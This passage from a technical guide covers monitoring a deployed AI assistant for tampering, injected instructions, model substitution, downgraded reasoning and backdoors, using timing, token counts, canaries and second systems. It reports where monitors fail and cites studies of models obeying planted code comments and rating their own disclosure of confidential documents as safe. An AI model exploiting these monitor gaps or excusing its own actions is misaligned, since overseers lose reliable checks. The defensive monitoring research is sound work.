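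The company can reduce this risk by choosing systems with different origins and giving them different sources. For example, the second system could take its deadlines from the contract database instead of the inbox. Removing the suspicious email from the second system's input would also help, as it does when the monitor reruns the assistant itself.

### Honest disagreement

Separately built systems often disagree when nothing has interfered with either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have gone off on the other 681. Kohli chose many items on which people also disagree, so disagreement would be less common on routine calculations. When the models were unanimous,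 their answer still differed from the majority view of 100 people 9% of the time. The models made such similar mistakes that Kohli calculates all nine provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

Even on problems with one right answer, ordinary errors can outnumber influenced responses. Suppose the email assistant and a second system each make 1,000 mistakes in a million responses a month and share 100 of them. The other 900 from each system produce about 1,800 disagreements. If all 100 influenced responses also produce disagreements, only about 5% of the disagreements come from outside influence. A disagreement alone doesn't show which system is wrong, or whether the cause was an error or an outside influence. A third system may show which answer differs from the other two, but staff still have to find the cause.

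For open-ended work, the monitor should compare only the parts that have a definite answer. For example, two good summaries of an inbox will differ in wording, order and emphasis. The monitor can extract the deadlines from each and raise an alarm only if a deadline is missing from one summary or has a different date.

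## Reading response times and computing effort

Some outside influence delays the assistant's answer without changing it. For example, a program on the server that inspects every message before passing it on will delay each response slightly. Engineers have used such delays for about two decades to find hidden code on ordinary devices, a technique called software attestation. A trusted machine gives the device a time limit to compute a checksum, a number that depends on every byte of the device's checking code. Tampered code either gives the wrong checksum or needs extra instructions to give the right one, which make it miss the time limit.

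### Timing a device that checks its own code

SWATT, one of the first methods of this kind, makes a small device read its memory in an unpredictable order and measures how long this takes. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2005), in *Pioneer*, applied the idea to a standard Intel processor. Their check has four steps:

1. The trusted machine sends a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The device uses that number to compute a checksum over its checking code, so it cannot prepare the answer in advance.
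3. The trusted machine stops the clock when the checksum arrives, and rejects it if it is late or wrong.
4. The checking code, which the trusted machine can now rely on, sends back a fingerprint of the program that is about to run and starts that program.

The device computes the checksum in a loop, which has to run long enough for tampering to cost more time than the network could hide. The minimum number of repetitions is

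$$n > \frac{c\,a}{o}$$

where $c$ is the processor's clock speed, $a$ is the most time that a tampered device could gain elsewhere, and $o$ is the number of extra clock cycles that tampering costs per repetition. The processor ran at 2.8 billion cycles per second. Seshadri and colleagues put $a$ at 0.2516 milliseconds, nearly all of it network delay, and $o$ at 0.6 cycles. This gives about 1.17 million repetitions, which they rounded up to 1.25 million and then doubled to allow for variation in the network. Even the cheapest tampering then added about 0.54 milliseconds, while the time limit allowed only 0.25 milliseconds for the network.

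In two hours of tests at each of two places on a local network, Pioneer detected every tampered run. At one place, 5 of 60 honest runs were also late because the network was slower than estimated.

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, adapted the technique to graphics chips, which run most language models. A graphics chip runs thousands of calculations at once, so hidden code could run alongside a checksum that used only part of the chip. SAGE keeps the whole chip busy to prevent this. On an Nvidia A100, a loop of 428 instructions, repeated 100,000 times, took an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds, and reported a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. After a false alarm, the check starts again.

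Ivanov and colleagues then added a single instruction that does nothing. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum over 100 runs was 0.4966 seconds, above the threshold. They conclude that nobody could add even one instruction without a detectable delay, which is slightly too strong because 100 runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. The result also comes from a simplified version of SAGE. The complete design includes code that rewrites itself as it runs, to protect against one kind of tampering. With that code, SAGE used only 75% of the chip's capacity, and its loop was about 20 times as long, which makes an added instruction harder to notice.

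SAGE also assumes that the verifier runs in a protected part of the same machine's main processor, so there is almost no network delay. It assumes that the verifier knows the exact chip, number of cores and clock speed, that no faster chip can help with the calculation, and that the software controlling the graphics chip is trustworthy. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), a review of the field, notes that software-based methods often assume a direct connection and a device that contacts nobody else during the check.

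More recent work has tried to prove how long an honest answer must take. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, criticise SWATT and Pioneer for having no proven limit on how much hidden work a device could fit into the allowed time. They use a challenge for which earlier theorists had proved such a limit, in which the device evaluates a polynomial whose terms depend on its memory contents. If the polynomial has degree $d$ and the challenge contains $k$ random values, any correct calculation on an idealised computer takes at least $(6k-4) \times 6d$ clock cycles, except with tiny probability.

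Doku and Dinda's prototype makes an inexpensive ARM processor scan 192 kilobytes of its fastest memory 500 times, which takes about ten seconds. Malware that hides during the scan has to move to slower storage and back, and the delays add up over the 500 passes. The prototype detected malware consisting of a single instruction, with almost no misses and few false alarms. However, it needs a separate timing device with a steady connection to the processor, and real chips behave less predictably than the idealised computer in the proof.

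### The parts of a language model's response time

These methods work because the device repeats a fixed calculation on a known chip with nothing else running. The email assistant does different work each time, on a server shared with other customers and reached over the internet. The standard deviation was about 0.2% of the average time in SAGE, but it could easily be 25% for a language model's everyday responses.

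The response time is the sum of five parts:

$$t = t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{read}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i + t_{\text{tools}} + t_{\text{network}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the model produces, including any reasoning, and $g_i$ is the time it takes to produce token $i$. All five parts vary without any outside influence:

| Part | What changes it in normal operation |
|---|---|
| Waiting in a queue | The load from other customers, and how the server groups requests into batches |
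| Reading the input | The length of the input, and whether the server has cached (stored) its earlier work on the same text |
| Producing tokens | The length of the answer, the batch size, the type of chip, and whether a draft model proposes tokens in advance |
| Tool calls | The speed of the email server or database, and whether it has cached the result |
| Network delay | Distance, congestion, and how the service groups tokens into packets |

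Caching can make a second request much faster than the first, even if the two are identical. If the assistant's standing instructions are several pages long, the server may process them once and reuse the result for every employee. The next request after the server clears its cache will be slow, even though nothing is wrong.

With speculative decoding, the time also depends on how predictable the text is for the draft model. Suppose each round of drafting and checking takes 0.04 seconds. If the main model keeps four tokens per round on routine text, a 100-token answer takes 25 rounds, or 1 second. If it keeps only one per round on unusual text, an answer of the same length takes 4 seconds.

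An outside observer can detect such differences. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) describes a test on several OpenAI models in which researchers used the delays between packets to distinguish two requests with 94.7% accuracy. They illustrated the effect with a request for the first 50 numbers, which are easy to predict, and one for 50 random numbers. They also found that packets do not always contain exactly one token, so a long gap may mean only that the service grouped several tokens together.

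The monitor can separate some of these parts. Most services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready (*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, 2025). The time before the first token mainly reflects queueing and reading the input, and the later gaps mainly reflect how fast the model produces tokens. Both include some network delay. The assistant's log can show how long it waited for each tool.

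Load changes quickly, so the monitor also needs recent measurements of normal delay. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes sending a request every minute to estimate network delay, server delay and the time per token. The company could do the same with a canary question whose answer always has the same length. If the canary takes 0.3 seconds longer than usual, the assistant's other responses will probably be slow then too.

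### How many responses a timing test needs

A delay that is too small to notice in one response can still show up in an average. If normal times have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the influence adds $\delta$ to every response, the number of responses needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_F + z_D)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The two $z$ values come from the bell curve. For a false-positive rate of 1%, $z_F$ is 2.33, and for a detection rate of 95%, $z_D$ is 1.64.

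Suppose the assistant's responses take 4 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1 second, and a hidden step adds 0.2 seconds to each. The formula gives $(3.97 \times 1 / 0.2)^2$, or about 400 responses. The average of 400 normal responses has a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, so the monitor would raise the alarm if the average exceeded about 4.12 seconds.

Most of the variation in this example comes from answer length and server load, which the monitor can measure. If correcting for them reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 seconds, the monitor needs about 16 responses by the formula. In SAGE, the added instruction increased the average by 0.0036 seconds, or four standard deviations, so by the same formula a single run is enough.

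To correct for length, the monitor first estimates how long normal answers of different lengths take. Suppose they take 1 second plus 0.02 seconds per token under normal load. An answer of 150 tokens should then take 4 seconds, and one of 250 tokens should take 6. If they actually take 4.3 and 6.1 seconds, the shorter answer is more suspicious, even though it took less time. The monitor therefore tests the differences, 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, instead of the raw times.

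This correction also removes part of the evidence. If a planted instruction makes the assistant write a longer answer, the model will predict a longer time and the difference may be close to zero. The monitor therefore has to track answer length and the number of steps separately.

The formula applies when the company already knows the normal average precisely. If it must estimate that average from a sample of the same size, it needs about twice as many responses in each sample. Response times also tend to have a long tail of very slow cases. An average of 400 responses will usually follow a bell curve fairly closely despite the tail, but an average of 16 may not, so the company should check the false-positive rate on real data from normal operation.

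Responses from the same hour are not independent, because they share server load. If a shared delay varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, collecting more responses within one hour will not average it out. The company can spread its measurements over many hours, or subtract the delay of a canary question sent at the same time.

A rare influence is much harder to detect. If the hidden step runs on only 10% of responses, the average delay falls from 0.2 to 0.02 seconds and the test needs 100 times as many responses, or about 1,600 after the correction. If it runs on 100 of the assistant's 1,000,000 monthly responses, the test needs about 1.6 billion, more than a century of the assistant's responses. A single influenced response is detectable only if its delay is large compared with the variation that remains after the correction.

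### Recognising a model by the gaps between tokens

The gaps between tokens contain more information than the total time. Two models may take the same average time to answer, but one may produce tokens evenly and the other in bursts. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to identify which model was answering, without reading the text. Their classifier had an F1 score of 85% when tested on a different day from its training data. Changing the network altered the pattern considerably but did not erase it. The score fell to 74% on different networks and to 71% through a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted connection to an intermediate server.

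A larger test in September 2026 had much higher accuracy under easier conditions. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to ten open-weight models, 100 times each, and recorded the encrypted traffic from the 60,000 interactions. They described each one with 168 measurements of packet timing, size, direction and order. A classifier identified the right model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the share of correct identifications for each model, averaged across models), compared with 10% for guessing.

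The classifier always had to choose among ten models that had been measured in advance. A company checking for a substituted model may encounter one it has never measured, so it needs a threshold for "none of these". The researchers also ran the models on their own server instead of using commercial services, and the 97.7% result relies on packet sizes as well as timing. Pouryousef and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between packets depend on the serving software and how tokens are grouped into packets, as well as the time needed to produce tokens.

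The prompt also affects timing. With the model held fixed, a classifier could identify which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as mathematics or summarisation, with a mean accuracy of 76.7%. A monitor that compares the gaps in this week's contract summaries with those in last week's calendar replies could therefore mistake a change in the assistant's work for a change of model, a problem that canary questions avoid.

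Even when the questions are identical, a timing fingerprint depends on both the model and the server it runs on. If a provider moves the expected model to newer chips, its timing will probably change, while a different model of similar size on the same chips might have similar timing. The tests that compare answers, described earlier, provide more direct evidence of identity. Timing is a useful addition because the monitor can measure it on every ordinary response without sending extra questions. Delays can also leak information. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred conversation topics from the packet sizes and timing of 28 models' responses. Releasing tokens at fixed intervals reduces this leak but also removes the timing signal the monitor needs.

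### Checking whether the model did the reasoning

Many models have settings, such as "low", "high" and "max", that let the customer choose how much the model reasons before answering. Higher settings often use several times as many reasoning tokens, which take time and cost money. A reseller on a fixed subscription can save money by reducing the setting, while one that charges by the token can earn more by raising it. The model stays the same in both cases, so a test of its identity may not detect the change. Researchers suspected reduced reasoning at the three resellers whose Gemini-2.5-flash did badly on a medical examination.

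Response times can reveal a crude reduction in computing effort. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) sent problems to Gemini 3 Flash through a relay they controlled. Answers took 34.1 seconds at the paid-for setting and 7.6 seconds when the relay secretly lowered it. But a dishonest relay operator can alter the response times and the reported token counts, so the paper's method, SWAP, uses only the answers.

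SWAP sends each problem once at the paid-for setting and once at a low setting, in random order. The problems are hard enough that the low setting often fails, and a program can check the answers. If the relay treats both requests the same, the two answers are equally likely to be the better one, but if it delivers the extra reasoning, the paid-for answer should be better more often.

The evidence accumulates through bets, as in the anytime-valid tests described earlier, but the hypothesis that the test bets against is that the relay is cheating. If the paid-for answer wins $s$ of the $d$ pairs that are not tied, the evidence is

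$$E = \int_0^1 (1+f)^s (1-f)^{d-s}\,df$$

where $f$ is the share of its money that a gambler bets on the paid-for answer each time. The integral averages over all possible shares, so nobody has to choose one in advance. SWAP certifies the service when $E$ reaches 20, which limits the probability of certifying a cheating relay to 5%. If the paid-for answer wins every time, the evidence grows like this:

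| Wins in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 18.1 | 31.9 |

Seven straight wins are therefore enough. With equal treatment and no ties, their probability would be only 1 in 128.

SWAP could audit 20 of 27 models from 11 providers. For six of the others, the low setting did about as well as the high one on every type of problem tested. The settings did differ for the seventh, Claude Fable 5.2, but an audit would have cost more than $10, while most of the successful audits cost less than $0.20. On the controlled relay, SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones.

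The researchers then audited seven commercial relays. One passed every test, and each of the other six failed on at least one model. Of 89 audits, 69 ended in certification, 9 pointed to a downgrade and 11 to an upgrade, in which requests for little or no reasoning got more than the customer asked for. On one relay that upgraded requests, a single low-effort request cost about five times as much as on a relay that followed the setting. The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on four relays show the different patterns. The score is the average mark for the answers, from 0 to 1:

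| Relay | Score, paid-for setting | Score, low setting | Time, paid-for setting | Time, low setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | 9.2 s | 1.3 s | Certified |
| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | 14.3 s | 1.7 s | Certified |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.7 s | 1.8 s | Downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | 9.6 s | 7.8 s | Upgrade |

Here the times match the scores. Relay C spent under two seconds on both requests, and relay G spent almost as long on the low setting as on the paid-for one. In three of the nine downgrades, however, the paid-for answers took longer than on an honest service, so a monitor that relied on timing alone could have missed them.

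A failed audit doesn't prove cheating, because the models change. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference in accuracy between the two settings ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 on four dates about two weeks apart. When the difference is small, an honest relay may run out of attempts before the evidence reaches 20. A successful audit shows only that the paid-for request received more than the low setting, so the customer may still have received less than they paid for.

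### Longer reasoning when models answer falsely

The amount a model reasons can also change when something makes it answer differently. People tend to take longer to lie than to tell the truth. In October 2026, Morales, Dominik and colleagues tested whether language models similarly use more reasoning tokens when prompted to answer untruthfully (*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*).

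Three open-weight models, Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B, each answered 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions asked the model to apply a rule, some asked about facts, and some asked what a person should do. Standing instructions told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without regard for the truth. The researchers repeated every combination of question and role, and kept 20 complete rounds for Gemma, 19 for GPT-OSS and 11 for Qwen.

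The models nearly always followed the first two instructions. As truth-tellers, they chose the right answer at least 99.9% of the time, and as liars they chose a wrong one 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers left out the exceptions. The table shows how much less the models reasoned when telling the truth:

| Model | Fewer tokens than when lying | Fewer tokens than when indifferent to truth | Correct answers when indifferent |
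|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% | 51.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% | 75.3% | 41.2% |

Qwen used about three times as many reasoning tokens when lying as when telling the truth, GPT-OSS about twice as many, and Gemma about 11% more. The 11% figure understates Gemma's difference because it covers only the answers for which Gemma reasoned, and Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4% of truthful runs but only 5.8% of lying ones.

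The effect was not universal. On factual questions, Gemma used only 1.6% fewer tokens to tell the truth than to lie, which could easily be chance. Morales and colleagues suggest that these questions needed too little reasoning to show a difference. They had also predicted that indifference to the truth would take the least reasoning, since the model would not need to work out the right answer, but it took about as much as lying for Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29% more than lying for Qwen. The models also seem to have interpreted the instruction to be indifferent in different ways. Random choices would have been right 25% of the time, but GPT-OSS was right on about three-quarters of the questions and Gemma on about one in eight.

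#### What token counts add to clock time

Token counts avoid much of the noise in response times. If a reply takes 8 seconds instead of 4, the time alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned for longer or the server was busy. If the number of reasoning tokens has also doubled, the model produced more text. If it hasn't changed, the company should check whether the delay came from the queue, the tools, the network or the speed of the chip. Counts are sometimes available even when the reasoning is not. As of September 2026, OpenAI's interface hid the raw reasoning but reported its exact length.

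Morales and colleagues measured the correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the total time. For the models they ran on their own computers, it was 0.97 for Gemma and above 0.999 for Qwen. For GPT-OSS, which they used through a commercial service, it was 0.78. They also cite a correlation of only 0.37 from *Time Will Tell*, between token counts and generation times for GPT-4o over the internet. Clock time can therefore be a poor substitute for a token count when a model is used through a commercial service.

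The company can time responses itself, but it relies on the provider for the token count, which a relay can change. The count also doesn't measure work outside the model, such as a program that copies messages. Comparing response time with the token count is more useful than relying on either alone. A longer time without more tokens suggests a slower service, while a large reported count with an unusually short time may mean that the count is wrong or that a draft model sped up the answer.

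#### Why a spike does not establish a lie

The experiment compared averages over many answers to the same questions. It did not test whether anyone could recognise a single false answer from its length. A company that sees the assistant use 600 reasoning tokens usually doesn't know how many a truthful answer to that request would have taken. A harder question could easily double the count by itself.

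Playing a liar also adds work that has little to do with deception. A liar has to find the correct answer, as a truth-teller does, and then choose among three wrong ones. In some of their reasoning, the models considered what the role required, whether the instruction was a test, or whether their chosen answer fit the role. They may also have reasoned for longer because they were trained to be honest. An instruction to play any unusual role might therefore cause a similar spike, and a model with a built-in habit of giving a particular false answer might show none.

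Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Morales and colleagues cite an analysis of four models, including GPT-OSS, that reasoned for longer when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to. They also cite a small earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5-turbo, a model without separate reasoning, wrote fewer tokens when it was deceptive. Whether deception raises or lowers the token count may depend on the model and on which tokens the monitor counts.

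A spike in the count also does not show that the cause came from outside. In this experiment, the researchers put the instruction to lie in the standing instructions, which the company normally controls. The same text in a planted email might produce the same spike, so a monitor cannot tell from the count whether an instruction was authorised. The assistant might also reason for longer because it has noticed a planted instruction and is working out how to ignore it, in which case the spike would accompany a correct answer. A monitor can use an unusual count to choose which responses to examine more closely, but it needs other evidence to find the cause.

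## What an alarm proves and what silence leaves open

An alarm from any of these checks means only that a score crossed a threshold. If the company calibrated the threshold well, something has probably changed, but the cause could be an attack, a software fault or a harmless setting that the reference doesn't cover. In *API-TAIL*, for example, the developer of one of the audited models serves it with a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. If the auditors had left such penalties out of their normal cases, the developer's own service would have failed the audit.

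### From an alarm to a cause

The company should start with the explanations that are common and cheap to rule out:

1. Repeat the test on fresh data, under the same conditions.
2. Check whether the model, software, hardware or server load has changed.
3. Find out which requests are affected and which are not.
4. Apply a second kind of check that relies on a different reference.
5. Only then infer a cause.

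If a test has a 1% false-positive rate and is repeated on independent data, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 10,000. A repeat that raises no alarm is harder to interpret, because many faults are intermittent. Twenty repeated requests have a 97% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once if it handles 16% of requests, but only a 15% chance if it handles 0.8%.

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation that followed roughly this order. Users had complained that Codex, the company's coding agent, was getting worse. OpenAI first reduced what could differ between users by removing more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn on parts of the software for some users) and moving its own staff to the same set-up as its customers. It also changed its feedback tool so engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved.

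OpenAI then tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them. Engineers also compared the raw tokens that different software versions had sent to the model over several months. They found two extra newline characters, a real change that had no effect on performance. Some answers had switched to another language mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean, because of a bug in the software that forces output into a required format. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI found no single large fault that explained all the complaints.

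The pattern of affected requests often suggests where to look next:

| Affected requests | Where to look first | Useful second check |
|---|---|---|
| All requests since a certain date | An updated model, setting or standing instruction | The same questions, sent to the official service |
| Those handled by one server or type of chip | Hardware or serving software | Replay, scored separately for each server |
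| Those sent through one relay | The relay | The same requests, sent directly |
| Conversations containing one document | A planted instruction | A rerun without the document |
| Inputs containing one phrase | A backdoor | A rerun without the phrase, or a model of different origin |

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps can change which cause is more likely. Suppose that over ten years, harmless updates set off the canary alarm 120 times and tampering sets it off once. Any given alarm is then 120 times as likely to come from an update as from tampering. If the provider announces 95% of its updates, checking the announcements explains 114 of the alarms and leaves six unannounced updates and the one case of tampering. Suppose the company then finds that the anomaly affects only emails to outside addresses. If 1% of updates and half of tampering cases produce that pattern,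 the expected numbers are 0.06 updates and 0.5 cases of tampering, so tampering is now about eight times as likely as an update.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed its serving bugs

A faulty performance optimisation at Anthropic put Thai characters in some English answers, an error that looks like a sign of tampering. On 25 August 2025, the company misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect customers who used the models through other companies' platforms, which suggested that the models themselves were sound.

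The routing bug lasted much longer. It began on 5 August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August and deployed a fix on 4 September. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. After that, their messages tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others had none, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

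A third bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround in August, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. The three bugs are easy to confuse even in hindsight. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Thai and Chinese characters to the dropped tokens, while Anthropic's account gives the two problems separate causes.

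Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Apart from Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes, it gives several reasons why these failed:

- The company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.
- Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a common cause.
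- Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them to a routine change in load balancing that day.

The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems. It also tests for unexpected characters before releasing changes. Replaying a random sample of responses would probably have revealed the stray characters too.

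Replay would not have detected the problems described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Complaints again suggested a general decline, but Anthropic quickly established that the servers running the model were unaffected. The causes were three changes to the product around it. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The third added a standing instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation Anthropic ran afterwards. In each case the model presumably processed its input correctly, so its output would have matched that of a trusted copy given the same input.

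Sometimes strange output does come from an unauthorised change. In May 2025, Grok gave responses about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI attributed them to a change to Grok's prompt that bypassed its code review. Users of Grok and Claude could see only that the output was odd, and each company had to examine its own systems to find the cause.

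### How much a clean result rules out

A monitor may stay silent because it never checked an influenced response. The sampling formula for replay applies to any monitor. If a share $p$ of responses is influenced, a 95% chance of including at least one requires a random sample of size

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If one response in 1,000 is influenced, the monitor therefore has to check about 3,000.

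Even then, the monitor might miss the influenced response. If its detection rate is $D$, it needs about $3/(pD)$ responses for a 95% chance of raising at least one real alarm. With a detection rate of 60% and one influenced response in 1,000, it needs about 5,000 responses. Over those, it would raise three real alarms on average, and about 50 false ones at a 1% false-positive rate.

The same formula shows how much a clean result rules out. If a monitor with a 60% detection rate checks 3,000 random responses from last month and finds nothing, the company can be 95% confident that influence affected fewer than one response in 600. This applies only to last month and to kinds of influence for which the 60% figure holds. If the monitor checks responses only during office hours, the result doesn't cover responses produced at night.

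The company can keep measuring the detection rate by adding harmless test cases, such as emails with planted instructions to write to an address it controls. If the monitor catches all 60 of 60 such cases, its detection rate for that kind of influence is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If it starts to miss them, its silence about the other emails is only weak evidence that there was no such influence.

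### Why subtle influence needs more data

The calculation above assumes that the monitor has a fair chance of recognising a single influenced response. If each influenced response looks normal on its own, the evidence lies in how often each kind of response occurs. One measure of the difference is the squared Hellinger distance,

$$H^2 = \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the normal share of response $i$ and $q_i$ is its share under the influence. A standard result, which Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) build on in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, is that even the best possible test needs a number of samples proportional to $1/H^2$, up to a constant factor.

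Suppose a canary question normally gets "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. One kind of influence makes the answer "yes" whenever it acts, and another makes it "maybe", which never occurs normally. The table gives $1/H^2$ for each:

| Share of answers influenced | Influenced answer is "yes" | Influenced answer is "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 100 | about 5 |
| 10% | about 400 | about 10 |
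| 2% | about 10,000 | about 50 |

When the share falls from 20% to 10%, the number of samples needed doubles for "maybe" but quadruples for "yes". If the influenced answers were also half "yes" and half "no", $H$ would be zero, and no number of samples would reveal the influence.

The results in *API-TAIL* follow the same pattern. These are the detection rates when a provider that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B sends some requests to another model. Each audit used 200 short answers:

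| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier version of the same size | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Longer answers usually, but not always, made detection easier. When the earlier Qwen model came from the developer's own platform and answered with ordinary user settings, the audit detected it 7% of the time at a 25% share and never at a 10% share, even with twice as many requests.

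The reference is never an exact description of normal behaviour either. Vallinayagam and colleagues study tests in which some of the data come from neither distribution, for example when a few responses reflect an unlisted but harmless setting. A very small amount of this contamination hardly matters. But they constructed examples in which slightly underestimating the contamination makes a standard test no better than chance, even with unlimited data. If the company has underestimated normal variation, collecting more responses may not make the verdict more reliable.

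Limits on computation can also keep a backdoor hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable by any efficient test. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor cannot have this cryptographic protection if it enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender who runs the same procedure on as many labelled examples can learn it too. This is little help to a customer who has neither the training procedure nor examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

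### Which check detects which influence

The table assumes that each check works as intended and has enough data:

| Influence | Replay on a trusted copy | Canary questions | Rerun with altered input | Record of past behaviour | Second system | Timing and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction that causes an action | No | No | Usually | If the action is unusual | If it doesn't read the same text | Rarely |
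| False fact in a document | No | No | Rarely | If it leads to something new, such as an unknown address | If it uses another source | No |
| Altered standing instructions | If the copy uses the approved ones | Often | No | If the record is older | If it uses the approved ones | If answers change length |
| Another model for all requests | Yes | Usually | No | Often | Where the answers differ | Often, but new hardware can look the same |
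| Another model for a few requests | If the sample includes them | Rarely | No | Rarely | Where the answers differ | Rarely |
| Faulty serving software | If the sample includes affected responses | If the questions reach the fault | No | If the output changes visibly | If the solution is wrong | If it causes delays |
| Backdoor, trigger present | If the copy has clean weights | If the questions contain the trigger | If the alteration removes the trigger | If the record contains no triggered cases | If it lacks the backdoor | Rarely |
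| Backdoor, trigger absent | If the copy has clean weights | If the reference answers are older | No | No | No | No |
| Secret copying of messages | No | No | No | No | No | If it causes delays |

Another check helps only if it covers a gap the existing checks leave. For example, replay and canary questions both miss the fake marketing email. Canary questions and reruns on altered input together cover substituted models and most planted instructions.

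Combining checks helps less if the influence was already present when the company made its references. The canary answers, the behavioural record and the normal response times would all come from a substitute model if the provider had already switched to one. Reference answers from the official service or from a second model of different origin could reveal this, unless the influence reaches them too.

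Secret copying doesn't change the answers, and if it is fast enough, it doesn't change the timing either. The company would have to look for it in network logs or limit who handles its messages.

### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor that is a language model may read the same planted instruction as the assistant and obey it. It may also judge answers too favourably when they resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues found when models graded other models' work. If the assistant and the monitor are the same model, the layout of the conversation can add another bias.

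In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and computer commands. They presented the actions either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or as something the model had just done. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it seemed to be their own.

In one test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code asking for insecure changes and kept only the cases in which the model had obeyed. In one set-up, the bias made the model five times as likely to approve the resulting code. In another test, the models rated whether their code was correct. The AUC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the code, and 0.89 when it came in the same response. Some individual ratings changed much more. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing confidential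 documents as a risk of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and as 0 when it had just disclosed them itself.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to depend on the layout of the conversation. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. Ordinary tests can easily miss it because they often use code from another model, on which the AUC was 0.99 whichever layout the researchers used. The experiments were short and fairly simple, so the size of the effect in long tasks is uncertain. The remedy is easy, though. The company can copy the action and the relevant history into a new conversation before asking for a rating.

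Khullar and colleagues point out that this resembles collusion, since the monitor is lenient towards a copy of itself, but that such leniency requires no plan or hidden goal. A company that finds it should not treat it as strong evidence of scheming. A monitor that is not scheming may still be unreliable.

### Would capable AI systems collude?

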